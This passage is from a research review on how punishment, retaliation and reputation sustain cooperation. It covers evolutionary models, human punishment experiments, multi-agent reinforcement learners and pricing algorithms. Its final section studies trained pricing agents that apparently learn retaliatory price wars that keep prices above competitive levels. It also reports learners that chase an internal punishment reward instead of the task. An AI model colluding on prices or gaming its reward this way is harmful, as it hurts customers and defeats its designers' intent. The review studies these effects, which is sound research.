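Wen and colleagues also tested a version in which players punished their neighbours' neighbours, defending the players next to them rather than themselves. With a fine of 0.2, this produced full cooperation when each fine cost the punisher less than 0.02. But each player now had up to sixteen possible targets, so the total cost of punishing rose quickly with the cost per fine. Cooperation collapsed when each fine cost 0.1, compared with 0.15 when players punished their own neighbours.

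### A reputation for fighting back

A punisher may also recover its losses later if would-be attackers learn about the punishment and leave the punisher alone. Finding out takes effort, which Berger and De Silva include in their model. In their game, a passer-by can take an owner's resource, worth *v*, or respect it. If robbed, the owner can yield or fight, and a fight lowers each side's payoff by *c* on average. Before deciding whether to take the resource, the passer-by can give up an amount *a* to learn how the owner responded to the last theft.

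Suppose that a share f of owners always fight and the rest always yield. The passer-by then earns on average:

- Always take: (1 − f)v − fc
- Check, and take only from owners who yielded: (1 − f)v − a
- Always respect: 0

With the simulation values v = 1, c = 1.5 and a = 0.1, checking is a thief's best strategy when between about 7% and 90% of owners fight. Below that range, so few owners fight that the thief may as well attack without checking. Above it, too few owners yield for checking to be worth the effort.

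Similarly, an owner who fights loses 1.5 to each passer-by who always takes and saves 1 from each passer-by who checks. Fighting is therefore worthwhile only if there are more than 1.5 checkers for every passer-by who always takes. When nearly everyone attacks without checking, a reputation for fighting is worthless, and the best response is to yield.

The only evolutionarily stable state in this game is the one in which everybody takes and everybody yields. Deterrence is not stable because, if every owner fights, checking whether an owner will fight is wasteful and passers-by respect property without doing it. Owners who would yield can then spread by chance until theft is advantageous again. Yet deterrence persisted in a simulation with 10,000 agents. About 70% of agents respected property unconditionally, and a small amount of theft and fighting continued. About 20% checked first, which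 was enough to make fighting worthwhile for owners.

Retaliation lasted when information was easy to get and fights did serious harm. If fights do little harm, thieves lose little by attacking blindly, so they have no reason to check their targets first.

Theft became more common when passers-by could see an owner's last 35 responses instead of only the last one. Owners learned to fight just often enough to make theft unprofitable, which was 40% of the time in this model. Soon most owners had similar records, so checking them no longer helped passers-by. Passers-by who checked records disappeared, owners who always yielded returned, and theft took over. When passers-by see only the last response, they can't tell as precisely how often an owner fights, and in that version of the model fighting only some of the time is never the best strategy.

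Onlookers' memories of fights also matter. In Patrzyk and Takáč's simulations, agents of unequal strength played a prisoner's dilemma in pairs and could then fight. They cooperated with opponents who seemed stronger and defected against those who seemed weaker. "Avengers" were willing to fight defectors, "bullies" fought cooperators, "harassers" fought everyone and "pacifists" fought nobody. Onlookers remembered who won a fight and afterwards overestimated the winner's strength.

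Harassers did best, although in populations of 500 they coexisted with bullies. Avengers built their reputations more slowly because they passed up the easiest victories, which were over cooperators. This result is partly built into the model, since its agents cooperate only out of weakness. Still, it suggests that retaliation benefits the retaliator only if onlookers care how a fight began. If they notice only who won, beating up the weak is an easier way to become feared.

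Mutual fear sustained cooperation in small groups. In one run with 50 agents, both players cooperated in 75% of the final games, compared with about 20% on average when agents gained no reputation from fighting. With 500 agents, most opponents were strangers, and the stronger player exploited the weaker in 59% of games.

In a second version, bystanders could join the fights. "Rangers" fought defectors and "thugs" fought cooperators. Rangers who cooperated with everyone always lost to thugs, but those who defected against known defectors took over in 65% of runs under favourable conditions, including a small population. Chance differences early in a run could decide which coalition grew large enough to deter the rest.

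### Honour and weak police

In some human societies, people retaliate against an insult or a theft even when doing so could cost them far more than they lost. Psychologists call these *honour cultures*. Nowak, Gelfand and colleagues (2016), in *The Evolutionary Basis of Honor Cultures*, simulated the conditions in which such behaviour survives. Their agents lived on a grid of 100 by 100 cells and met mostly near neighbours. Each of four types started with a quarter of the population:

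- Aggressive agents attacked anyone who seemed weaker.
- Honour agents always fought back, even against a stronger attacker.
- "Rational" agents fought back if they were stronger and otherwise gave in.
- "Interest" agents called the police.

Fights reduced the strength of both sides, but the loser lost more. An agent died if its strength fell too low, and a new agent usually replaced it, using the strategy of one of the dead agent's contacts. Attackers could see an agent's reputation but not its strength. An agent gained reputation by fighting back, even if it lost, and lost reputation by giving in or calling the police.

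The researchers varied how often the police came and how much strength an agent needed to survive, and ran each of 5,500 combinations ten times. Honour agents survived in large numbers when the police were unreliable, even in very harsh environments. When the police came more than half the time, few honour agents remained, even in mild environments. Aggressive agents flourished and declined under the same conditions as honour agents.

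When police came 5% of the time, aggressive and honour agents rose and fell in a cycle. Aggressive agents spread first. Clusters of honour agents then formed along their borders and pushed them back. Once aggressors were scarce, rational agents replaced most of the honour agents, and the aggressors returned. The rational agents resemble second-order free riders, since they gain from the aggressors' defeat but avoid fights they would probably lose. Always fighting back was therefore an advantage only until it had made aggressors scarce.

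In one further experiment, the researchers removed the honour agents, and aggressive agents took over wherever the police were weak. In another, the researchers kept the honour agents but fixed their reputations at the starting level. The honour agents nearly disappeared, because their willingness to fight had been useful to them when others knew about it.

The pattern held when the researchers changed many of the model's settings. The evidence from real societies is weaker. People in countries whose constitutions contain more language about honour report less confidence in the police and courts. This fits the model, but norms of private revenge could also weaken the police.

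A reputation system that keeps order inside one group can also fail when groups mix. Fouka and Schläpfer (2019) modelled contact between people who earn respect by punishing and people who earn it by helping others. Each system can deter defection within its own group, but adding people from the punishing culture to the helping one could cause widespread conflict. Groups with similar systems were more likely to cooperate.

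### Punishing the cooperators

The optional public goods game above assumed that only contributors punish, but real players do not follow this rule. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter reported in *Antisocial punishment across societies* (2008) that some people pay to punish contributors. Rand and Nowak wrote in *The Evolution of Antisocial Punishment in Optional Public Goods Games* (2011) that this is generally rare in Western countries except as revenge for an earlier punishment. However, cross-cultural experiments have found substantial amounts that explicit revenge cannot explain. *Understanding and addressing cultural variation in costly antisocial punishment* suggests that people are less likely to punish contributors they see as members of their own group.

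Rand and Nowak studied the optional game again without the restriction on who could punish whom. A player could contribute, defect or stay out, and could punish any combination of contributors, defectors and those who stayed out, which makes 24 strategies. They calculated the outcome for 100,000 random sets of payoffs. Without punishment, players cooperated 34% of the time on average. When the only punishment allowed was contributors punishing defectors, the average rose to 87%. With all 24 strategies, it fell back to 34%.

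Fines protect whichever strategy is already established. Cooperators can keep out defectors by fining them, but players who opt out of the game can also fine cooperators to keep them out, and defectors can do the same to players who opt out. On average, about 40% of the population punished cooperators and 41% punished defectors. Cooperation was high only when fines were weak. The average fine was 0.11 in cases where cooperation exceeded 65%, compared with 7.45 across all cases.

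Most of the antisocial punishment in this model came from players who had declined the game and then paid to punish those who played it. The result depends on this behaviour, which is odd for someone who has withdrawn. Later work found that selection favours cooperation again if defectors can punish cooperators but those who stay out cannot. Rand and Nowak did find some support in two online experiments. People who chose to stay out of an optional game contributed less when they had to play, and punished high contributors more. But in the compulsory version of the model, selection never favoured cooperation, and defectors who punished cooperators were always the most common type.

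Hilbe and Traulsen replied in 2012 with *Emergence of responsible sanctions without second order free riders, antisocial punishment or spite*, in which reputation restores the link between punishment and cooperation. An opportunist has a reason to cooperate with someone known to punish defectors, but not with someone known to punish cooperators. Punishing defectors can therefore leave the punisher better off. But Berger and De Silva count this among the models that supply reputations at no loss of payoff and let players choose only between always retaliating and never retaliating. Their results show that both assumptions make deterrence easier.

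Coordinating punishment is only a partial remedy. In *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space*, García and Traulsen (2019) again allowed every strategy and found that players can come to coordinate their punishments. The resulting institutions had limited stability, partly because antisocial players can coordinate too.

### What punishing earned

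Evolutionary models assume that the strategies with the highest payoffs spread, so it matters whether people who punish earn more than those who don't. *Winners don't punish* (Dreber, Rand and colleagues, 2008) tested this with 104 participants who played repeated prisoner's dilemmas in pairs, with a 75% chance of another round after each one. A cooperator paid 1 unit to give the partner 2 units in one version and 3 in the other. A defector took 1 unit from the partner. In half the sessions, players had the third option of paying 1 unit to make the partner lose 4.

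| | Cooperation without punishment | Cooperation with punishment | Share of moves that punished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner gains 2 | 21.2% | 52.4% | 7.6% |
| Partner gains 3 | 43.0% | 59.7% | 5.8% |

Average earnings did not change significantly in either version, because the cost of punishing offset the gains from extra cooperation. In the sessions that allowed punishment, the players who punished most tended to earn least, and the five highest earners in the first version never punished.

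To check whether those winners had simply met nicer partners, Dreber and colleagues compared what players did immediately after a partner defected. The successful players usually defected back, as tit for tat does, while the unsuccessful ones punished. In this game, punishing left a player 2 units worse off than defecting. It took more from the partner, but it often led to further punishment or mutual defection instead of renewed cooperation.

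The result is strong evidence against punishing as a way to earn more in short two-person relationships, where players can retaliate more cheaply by defecting. It is weaker evidence that punishment is useless, because partners changed after each game, so a player who learned to cooperate after being punished benefited somebody else. The winners may have done well partly because others had paid to make defection risky, which would make the winners second-order free riders. Dreber and colleagues also acknowledge that punishment could raise average earnings in longer games. They suspect that it evolved for purposes other than cooperation, such as forcing weaker individuals to submit.

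### Vendettas

Many punishment experiments give the target no chance to retaliate. Fehl, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2012), in *I Dare You to Punish Me*, allowed retaliation by following each game with five rounds of punishment. In groups of four, 96 students each decided whether to put one euro into a pot that grew by a factor of 1.6. During the punishment rounds, everybody could see who had punished whom, and every 10 cents spent on punishing took 30 cents from the target. The students did this three times, each time with new partners. Another 42 students played five prisoner's dilemmas in pairs and could pay 50 cents to take 1.50 euros from their partner.

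The researchers counted a vendetta whenever one player punished another, the target hit back and the first player punished again. They found 71 in the groups, about one per group in each game, and 12 in the pairs, or about one in every nine games. Vendettas in the groups lasted nearly four of the five possible rounds, and 46% of them ended only when the punishment rounds ran out.

A vendetta followed 23% of the time when a contributor punished a free rider, and about half the time when a free rider punished a contributor or when both players had made the same choice. In later rounds, players reacted strongly to having just been punished, and they took greater revenge when the original fine was larger.

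All the students started with 20 euros. Those who took part in vendettas finished with 10.44 on average, and those who never did finished with 17.05. These averages compare people who behaved differently, so we can't tell from them what any one student would have earned by holding back. Cooperation did increase, with the share of contributors rising from 48% in the first game to 72% in the third.

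The difference between groups and pairs is less clear than the counts suggest. About 78% of the students in pairs cooperated from the start, compared with 48% in groups, so the pairs had less to punish. The rules for punishment also matter. In an earlier group experiment by Nikiforakis and Engelmann, players could punish again only if they had punished in the previous round, and they could spend all their remaining money on one punishment. Fehl and colleagues calculate that this experiment produced only 0.03 vendettas per group. Its players mostly avoided feuds by not punishing.

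Some students in the newer experiment found another way to avoid them. After the first game they could guess that the fifth round of punishment would be the last. In each of the next two games, about ten of the 96 made unusually large punishments, averaging close to 90 cents, in that round, when nobody could retaliate. Many were settling scores from earlier rounds.

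## Reinforcement learners that can punish

The students who saved their largest fines for the last round already knew how fines affect people. A reinforcement learner has to discover by trial and error that hurting a thief now can reduce theft later. It can learn this only if it tries punishing, the target changes its behaviour in response, and the benefit arrives soon enough for the learning rule to credit it to the punishment.

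### Why naive learners give up on punishment

Suppose a thief and a victim meet every round, and both are simple Q-learners with a learning rate of 0.1 that consider only the current round. Stealing gives the thief 5 points and the victim 0, while sharing gives each of them 3. The thief's Q-values start at 5 for stealing and 3 for sharing. After a theft, the victim can give up 1 point to take 4 from the thief, which leaves the thief with 1. If the victim punished every theft, sharing would become the thief's better choice.

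The first time the victim fines a thief, it loses 1 and gains nothing in return, so its score for punishing falls from 0 to −0.1, while its score for doing nothing stays at 0. From then on, it punishes only when it picks an action at random. If it picks at random 1% of the time, it fines about one theft in 200.

One fine lowers the thief's score for stealing only from 5 to 4.6. It takes seven fines in a row to push the score below 3, and any unpunished theft between fines raises it again. The victim therefore gives up after one fine when it needed to impose seven. Those seven fines would have taken seven points from the victim but earned it 3 extra points in every round that the thief went on sharing.

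Giving the victim some concern for the future does not solve this. The Q-learning formula accounts for the future through the best score available in the next situation. A single fine changes only the thief's table, which the victim can't see. The next situation therefore looks the same to the victim whether or not it punished, and punishing still scores one point lower than not punishing.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, describe the same problem for rewards. Training usually proceeds in episodes, and the algorithm credits an action only with what follows in the same episode. But the recipient of a reward changes its behaviour only after many updates, which generally span several episodes. In the two-player version of their Escape Room game, one player must pull a lever, losing 1 point, before the other can leave through a door and earn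 10. Ordinary policy gradient learners never solved the game. When the researchers gave them an action for rewarding each other, they sometimes solved it, but the results varied widely between runs.

Yang and colleagues then trained the agent that gave rewards on what its partner did after learning from those rewards, and the pairs came close to the maximum joint score of 9. Training an agent this way is a form of *opponent shaping*, which means choosing actions for their effect on what another agent will learn to do.

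In larger groups, second-order free riding adds to the difficulty, because the punisher gets only part of the benefit. But removing that problem isn't enough to produce cooperation. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, gave several existing kinds of learner the ability to punish in four games. One kind had a separate punishing network trained to maximise the whole group's reward. Neither this kind nor independent learners with a punishing action produced cooperation.

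Naive learners should do better when hurting another agent benefits them within the episode. This can happen if the co-player already responds to a hit, as the testers in Axelrod's tournament did, or if the hit disables a competitor.

### The gathering game

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, studied the second case. In their Gathering game, two agents move around a grid and earn 1 point for every apple they collect. Apples grow back after a fixed delay. Each agent can fire a beam straight ahead, and an agent that takes two hits drops out of the game for a while. Hitting a rival earns no points, so the only reason to do it is to collect apples without competition.

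Each agent was a naive learner with a deep Q-network, a neural network that replaces the table of scores. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired more often when apples grew back more slowly and when a hit kept the rival away for longer. They were much less aggressive where apples were plentiful and hits had brief effects. When the rate of firing changed during training, it nearly always went up.

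The benefit of a hit comes quickly enough for agents to learn from it. If a hit removes the rival for 25 steps and each step yields *x* extra apples, the hit is worth about 22*x* with a discount factor of 0.99, the researchers' default, but only about 9*x* with a factor of 0.9. Leibo and colleagues did find that agents fired more when they discounted the future less, except where apples grew back so fast that a single agent couldn't collect them all.

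Agents with larger networks also fired more, probably because hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples. In a second game, Wolfpack, two wolves could earn more by hunting together, and larger networks made the agents more cooperative. Extra capacity seems to have helped agents learn whichever behaviour was more complicated, whether aggressive or cooperative.

The study measured how often agents fired but not what provoked them, so it is evidence that learners can acquire aggression, not that they learned to retaliate. Some of the firing may have been defensive. When both agents were aggressive, they typically took turns knocking each other out, which gave each some time alone with the apples. An agent that never fired at an aggressive rival got no such time.

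Later games made the beam more like a punishment. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody cleans a polluted river, so an agent that stays in the orchard is a free rider. In the version described in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), a penalty beam takes 1 point from the user and 50 from the target, and puts the target out of play for 25 steps. *SocialJax* (2025), a collection of such games, includes public goods and shared resources. It also explains how to check that a game is a dilemma by comparing what cooperators and defectors earn as the number of cooperating co-players changes.

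Melting Pot, a collection of games released in 2021, tests agents among co-players they did not train with. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) uses two of these games, in which agents take on a colour that shows what work they last did, so others can recognise a free rider without having watched it. The first hit from an agent's beam freezes the target for 25 steps and marks it. If a marked target is hit again, it loses 10 points and is removed for 25 steps, but the mark fades if no hit follows within 50 steps. Unlike in Gathering, the target therefore gets a warning. The beam still removes competitors, so an agent that fires at a free rider may only be trying to get more berries for itself.

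### Learning to dominate and to submit

In the game of Chicken that Rachum and colleagues used, each choice has its full effect in the same round, so naive learners have no delay to bridge. If an opponent attacks with probability *q*, the average payoffs are:

- Attack: 5(1 − *q*) − 10*q* = 5 − 15*q*
- Yield: −2*q*

Attacking is better only if *q* is below 5/13, or about 38%. If one agent happens to attack a particular opponent more than 38% of the time early in training, the opponent learns to yield, which makes attacking even more profitable for the first agent. A small accidental difference can grow in this way until one agent always attacks and the other always yields, even though the reward does not favour rank as such.

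This requires agents to know whom they are facing. As Rachum and colleagues randomized more of the identities that agents saw, the difference in aggression within pairs shrank. Dominance depended on the pair rather than the individual, since an agent in the middle of the order attacked those below it and yielded to those above. Of the 248 different orders that emerged, only 17 contained cycles, in which A dominates B, B dominates C and C dominates A. In preliminary experiments with faster learning, the orders became unstable and agents changed rank.

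A few trained agents could pass on their group's order of who submits to whom to untrained newcomers. The researchers moved trained agents into groups of untrained ones, keeping the group size at six. With only two trained agents, the four newcomers reproduced a median of 80% of the old relationships among themselves, compared with about half expected by chance.

Rachum and colleagues describe the attacks of dominant agents as a punishing mechanism, because a subordinate that attacks its superior usually gets −10 instead of −2. But these agents see only who their opponent is, not what it did earlier, so a dominant agent attacks an obedient subordinate as readily as a rebellious one. The agents therefore learn aggression and submission, but not retaliation.

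### When the environment pays the punisher

Dasgupta and Musolesi (2025), in *Investigating the impact of direct punishment on the emergence of cooperation*, separated punishment from competition over food. Five agents played the repeated prisoner's dilemma in episodes of ten rounds. At the start of each episode, every agent either got a random partner or chose one by reputation, and the chosen agent could not refuse. After each round, either the two players could punish each other (*direct punishment*), or two agents that had not taken part could each punish one of the players (*third-party punishment*). Some populations had both kinds of punishment.

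Each agent had up to three small deep Q-networks, one for choosing partners, one for playing and one for punishing. The punishing network's only input was the two players' most recent actions. Reputations were public and accurate. An agent's reputation rose by 1 when it cooperated, fell by 1 when it defected, rose by 2 when it punished a defector and fell by 3 when it punished a cooperator. The researchers tested three forms of punishment (direct, third-party and both), each with and without partner selection. They trained agents 20 times under each of the six combinations, for 2,000 episodes each time.

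An agent that punished another lost 10 points and its target lost 3, but the environment gave a bounty to any agent that punished a defector. With a bounty of 7, the punisher lost 3 points overall. No population learned to punish, and all ended in defection, even those in which a punisher could gain reputation and attract partners. With a bounty of 12, the punisher gained 2 points overall, and populations learned to cooperate in all six combinations.

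These agents learned to punish for an immediate reward, much like the egoistic punishers of Li and colleagues. Their punishment deterred others as a by-product, but they did not have to discover this. The failure with the smaller bounty is more informative about naive learners, because in that case the punishers would have had to wait for their reward.

Among populations with the larger bounty, the form of punishment made a difference:

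| | Direct | Third-party | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final level of cooperation | Lowest | Higher | Highest |
| Speed of reaching it | Slowest | Fast | Fastest |
| Punishment of cooperators at the end | Almost none | Some | Some |
| Total reward at the end | Highest | Intermediate | Lowest |
| Effect of partner selection | More cooperation | Slightly slower learning | Slightly slower learning |

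With direct punishment, agents at first punished cooperators so often that cooperating was hard to learn, and most agents defected for about 350 episodes. The many defectors gave agents plenty of practice, and from about episode 140 they rapidly learned to punish only defectors. Cooperation then spread quickly. Once defectors were rare, agents seldom punished, which eased the pressure on the remaining defectors. With partner selection, around 10% still defected at the end.

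With third-party punishment, cooperation spread much earlier. Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that agents then met too few defectors to finish learning whom to punish, so they went on punishing some cooperators. Each of these mistakes reduced the group's total by 13 points, whereas punishing a defector reduced it by only 1, because the punisher gained 2 and the target lost 3. The most cooperative populations therefore also scored lowest, since they had twice as many opportunities to punish.

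Agents that could choose their partners learned to pick cooperators almost every time. With direct punishment, they also learned to favour agents that punished defectors. Partner selection also smoothed out small cycles in which cooperation rose, free riding followed, and punishment restored cooperation. The general pattern was similar in populations of 5 to 30 agents.

### What reputation is good for

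Dasgupta and Musolesi also tested which decisions benefit from information about reputation. They varied whether the networks for playing and punishing received reputations, while agents in all these populations could choose partners by reputation.

With third-party punishment, giving reputations to the playing network, which decides whether to cooperate, slowed learning at first but led to more cooperation after about 750 episodes. Agents could use the reputations to avoid being exploited. With direct punishment, the same information reduced cooperation. When the punishing network was given reputations, defection took over under both forms of punishment.

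The bounty probably explains part of the harm. It depended only on what the target had just done, so reputations distracted agents from the one fact that determined whether punishing would earn it. Punishing agents for their past also weakens their incentive to start cooperating, because a defector that does so may still be fined for its record.

Cooperation also depended on what an agent's reputation recorded. When reputation covered only the agent's punishing, cooperation was highest for the first 500 episodes but then fell well behind. Cooperation ended up highest when reputation covered both playing and punishing.

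Without punishment or partner selection, agents that saw reputations and past moves all ended up defecting. Dasgupta and Musolesi conclude that reputation works only alongside other mechanisms. Chiva Gil (2026) found otherwise in *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. There, 500 Q-learners played single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with random partners and saw whether each player's reputation was good or bad. They learned to cooperate under two of the rules tested for assigning reputations.

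The most successful rule, *Stern Judging*, gives a good reputation to agents that cooperate with well-regarded partners or defect against badly regarded ones, and a bad reputation to all others. An agent can then retaliate by withholding cooperation without damaging its own reputation. Under a rule that counted every defection as bad, the population ended up defecting. In Dasgupta and Musolesi's work, an agent's reputation also fell whenever it defected, whoever its partner was, which may be why reputation alone was not enough.

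Chiva Gil's agents received no extra reward for retaliating, so this study is a better example of learned retaliation than most of the studies of punishing actions. However, a central system assigned the reputations, and it made no errors. At first, agents that defected on everyone competed with agents that cooperated only with those in good standing. Once enough agents cooperated in this way, the rest quickly followed. Whether a population reached this tipping point depended partly on the learning algorithm.

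### Building in the motive

Designers can also reward agents internally for punishing. Vinitsky and colleagues gave each agent a classifier, a network trained on a public record of punishments to predict whether the group would punish a given behaviour. An agent that hit a target received a bonus if the classifier put the chance of punishment at 50% or more, and otherwise lost twice that amount. The researchers thus built in the motive to punish along with the group, and the agents learned whom to punish.

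In one game, agents could replant berries in three colours, and each colour grew faster the more of it there was. Everyone gained if all agents planted the same colour, but half preferred red berries and half preferred green. The other game was a version of Cleanup with two kinds of pollution, where apples grew well only if agents concentrated on cleaning up one kind.

Agents with the classifier earned more in both games than agents without it. They hit other agents about as often in the berry game and more often in the cleaning game, so the improvement must have come from a change in whom they hit. Agents without the classifier also used their beam, but achieved less cooperation with it.

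The agents enforced whatever norm took hold early, whether or not it was a good one. Some populations settled on planting blue berries, which none of the agents preferred, and punished those who deviated.

The researchers stopped the classifier from learning after 50 million steps, because cooperation otherwise rose sharply and then decayed. They suggest that once punishment had suppressed an offence, the classifier may have received no more examples of it and stopped classifying it as punishable. Alternatively, it may have learned from stray punishments of cooperators. When agents learned only from punishments they had witnessed themselves, cooperation still improved, but less.

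Agents can also learn to pursue an internal reward instead of the game's own reward. Tang and colleagues tried a method based on group norms in a coin-collecting game, and both agents ended up punishing every action. They earned the internal reward for punishing and never learned to collect coins.

In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), Köster and colleagues specified which acts were punishable and left the punishing to individual agents. Some of the rules were "silly", meaning that they banned harmless acts. According to Dasgupta and Musolesi, who took the idea of their bounty from this work, adding silly rules made agents less likely to punish those who had done nothing wrong. More rules mean more violations, and so more chances to practise punishing. Dasgupta and Musolesi object that the berry-collecting game was not a social dilemma, so the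 work leaves open whether silly rules would help where individual and group interests conflict.

### Punishing by rule

Some studies make punishment automatic instead of letting agents learn when to punish. Zhao and colleagues simulated a grid of Q-learners in which each cooperator had a 20% chance per round of punishing all its defecting neighbours. For each defector punished, the punisher lost *c* and the defector lost *p*. Agents learned only whether to cooperate, based on the number of cooperators among themselves and their four neighbours. They made a random move 1% of the time, and each simulation ran for at least ten million steps.

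When the cost of punishing was low, cooperation rose steadily with the size of the fine. When the cost was high, small fines reduced cooperation from 47%, the level without punishment, to almost nothing, and cooperation recovered abruptly as the fine increased. At a cost of 0.4, it died out with a fine of 0.62 and prevailed with a fine of 0.63.

Weak punishment did harm because cooperators had to punish defectors, which lowered their own payoffs. When the deduction for punishing was 0.4, a cooperator surrounded by four defectors lost an average of 0.32 a round by punishing them, in addition to what it lost by being exploited. Agents learned to avoid these losses by defecting. The result is a reason for caution about making agents punish whenever they cooperate, but it cannot show whether they would have chosen to punish.

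The outcome could also depend on a population's history. With a fine of 1 and a cost of 0.525, some populations ended in cooperation and others in defection. In successful runs, cooperation first declined, and then small clusters of cooperators formed and grew. The agents had learned to cooperate when at least two of the five, counting themselves, were cooperators, and to defect otherwise. This condition was easy to meet at the edge of a cluster, so clusters expanded. When Zhao and colleagues gradually raised the cost and then lowered it again, cooperation did not return along the same path. A population that has collapsed may therefore need a lower punishment cost to recover than it needed to sustain cooperation.

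*Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation* (APC), the method of Tang and colleagues, uses a more selective rule. Before the main training, each agent trains a network to predict which actions by another agent would reduce its own reward most. The network gives each action a probability, and an action counts as defection if its probability is above average, which means above 25% when there are four possible actions. The severity of the punishment is the action's probability divided by the highest probability of any action. If an action has a probability of 30% and the most harmful one has 60%, the punisher and the target each lose half as much reward as they would at full severity.

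A second rule sets how often to punish. The agent divides time into windows and counts the earlier windows in which punishment failed, meaning that the target's defections were not rare and either did not decrease or stayed close to their past average. Then:

probability of punishing = 1 − (failed windows ÷ earlier windows)

The agent's probability of punishing a defection starts at 100%. If punishment failed in three of five earlier windows, the probability is 40%. Against a target that always defects, it falls towards zero.

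The researchers first tested this in a public goods game with five players and a multiplier of 3. Free riding in this game gains a player 0.4, as in Hauert and colleagues' groups of five. Fines of more than 0.1 from each of the four co-players would outweigh this gain. In practice, fines of at least 0.3 produced full cooperation at every punishment cost tested, up to 1.4. A fine of 0.2 worked only when punishing cost 0.4 or less.

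They then used four more complex games. In the Coin Game, an agent gains 1 point from any coin it takes, but its partner loses 2 if the coin is the partner's colour. In the snowdrift game, clearing snow benefits everyone, but the agent that does it takes a penalty. The stag hunt rewards hunting together. In Foraging, some agents can harvest berries that permanently reduce the value of everyone else's. The table gives the group's total reward with the full method and with each part disabled, averaged over five runs.

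| Game | Full method | Untrained detector | Always punishing defections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin Game | 24.6 | 0.0 | 24.6 |
| Snowdrift | 119.6 | 31.8 | 119.5 |
| Stag hunt | 19.0 | 0.0 | 19.0 |
| Foraging | 439.3 | 60.6 | 438.8 |

Recognising harmful actions was essential. Adjusting the probability of punishing made almost no difference when all agents used the method, because they soon stopped defecting and there was little to punish. The totals also leave out the fines and the cost of imposing them, so they would not show savings from punishing less. The adjustment did matter against programs that defected whether or not they were punished, because an agent without it kept paying for useless fines.

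In these experiments, agents learned what harms them and how to avoid fines, but the designers had already decided that the agents should punish. The detector measures harm to the agent rather than wrongdoing, so it may flag a fair competitor that takes the last berry as a defector.

An agent that follows the rule for giving up stops losing reward by punishing opponents that will not change, but in a hostile population those opponents can then defect without being fined. An opponent that knew the rule could defect steadily until the punishments stopped. Tang and colleagues tested fixed programs and ordinary learners as opponents, but none that tried this strategy.

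## Testing whether learned retaliation is real: pricing algorithms

In most of the experiments above, designers supplied either the means of punishing or a reason to do it, such as a beam, a bounty or a built-in rule. A seller in a market needs none of these, because it can cut its own price to retaliate against a rival that undercuts it. If programs that learn only from their profits come to do this, they have learned to retaliate unaided. This would harm their customers, because the threat of a price war can keep prices high.

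Most of the studies below use the same simulated market, in which two sellers offer similar products that cost 1 to make. At the *competitive price* of 1.473, neither seller could earn more in that period by changing its price alone. The *monopoly price* of 1.925 maximises their joint profit. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) report in *Artificial Collusion* that each seller earns 0.338 a period if both charge the monopoly price and 0.223 if both charge the competitive price. If only one charges the competitive price, it earns 0.368 and the other earns 0.118. In this prisoner's dilemma, undercutting gains 0.030 once, but each period of price war afterwards loses 0.115, so even brief retaliation would make the cut unprofitable.

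Pricing also makes retaliation easy to test for. A researcher can stop the trained programs from learning, force one to cut its price, and watch how the other responds. The response can be hard to interpret, because when one program cuts its price, the other's most profitable reply is often to cut its own.

### The forced price cut

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, trained pairs of Q-learners in this market. Each seller could choose among 15 prices, from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price. It saw only the two prices from the previous period, so it could face 225 possible situations. Both sellers began by choosing prices at random and experimented less over time. Training ended when neither seller's preferred price in any situation had changed for 100,000 periods. Across 1,000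 sessions of the main experiment, the trained sellers earned on average 85% of the extra profit that monopoly prices would have brought them.

The researchers then forced one seller to cut its price for a single period, to the level that would maximize its immediate profit. The rival cut its price in response, and both prices gradually climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. When both had been charging 1.78, the rival's next price was about 1.54, regardless of the size of the forced cut. Cutting the price was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases and lowered the first seller's long-run profit by 3–4% on average.

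Calvano and colleagues interpreted this price war as learned punishment, and other results supported that interpretation. After a small cut, both sellers priced even lower in the next period before recovering, which is hard to explain if prices were just drifting back. Sellers without memory, which cannot punish, priced almost competitively. So did sellers that gave little weight to future profits, which earned only 16% of the extra profit at a discount factor of 0.35. In about half of the sessions, each seller's strategy was also a best reply to the other's.

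No seller learned *grim trigger*, the strategy of cooperating until the other side defects once and then defecting forever. Calvano and colleagues attribute this to the sellers' experimentation during training, because under grim trigger a single random price cut would have trapped both in a price war.

### Patterns that look like punishment

Den Boer and colleagues objected that strategies without reward and punishment can produce the same price pattern. They also studied a version with only two prices, the competitive and the monopoly price, in which each seller has just 16 possible strategies. Only three of these formed an equilibrium when both sellers used them: always defecting, grim trigger, and win-stay, lose-shift. In 1,000 simulated runs, about 41% of pairs ended up playing win-stay, lose-shift and 2% grim trigger, while 53% did not reach an equilibrium. With so few options, Q-learners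 can therefore sometimes learn a rule that answers defection with defection.

Other critics questioned whether the price wars were a response to a rival's price cut. *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes* (Epivent and Lambin, 2024) found that price wars followed price rises as well as cuts. A seller that wants to protect high prices has little reason to punish a rival for raising its price. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (Courthoud, 2021) showed that sellers can sustain high prices through "self-punishment", using strategies that ignore the rival's actions. Checking whether a program uses its rivals' prices is therefore not a sufficient test for collusion.

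Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) ran several such tests in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*. They trained 1,024 pairs of algorithms in the same market, stopped the learning, and first repeated the forced price cut test. The rival's price fell in 1,013 pairs, and both prices returned to their earlier level or cycle in 1,006. The researchers then looked for three signs of a punishment scheme, which should respond to departures from an established course, track the opponent it is meant to discipline, and make deviating unprofitable.

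The agents responded to departures, including harmless ones. After a forced price rise, the rival's price fell in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, from an average of 1.78 to about 1.51. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept that a punishment scheme may react to any departure, so they also examined the return to high prices. Once both agents have stopped learning, the two agents' latest prices determine their next ones. The researchers traced all 225 price combinations and found that in 914 pairs every combination eventually led to the same resting point. Prices in these pairs would therefore have recovered after any disturbance.

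Training did make this recovery faster and more reliable. Trained pairs returned to their earlier prices in 99% of trials and took about five periods, compared with 70% of trials and about 14 periods for pairs with randomly filled tables.

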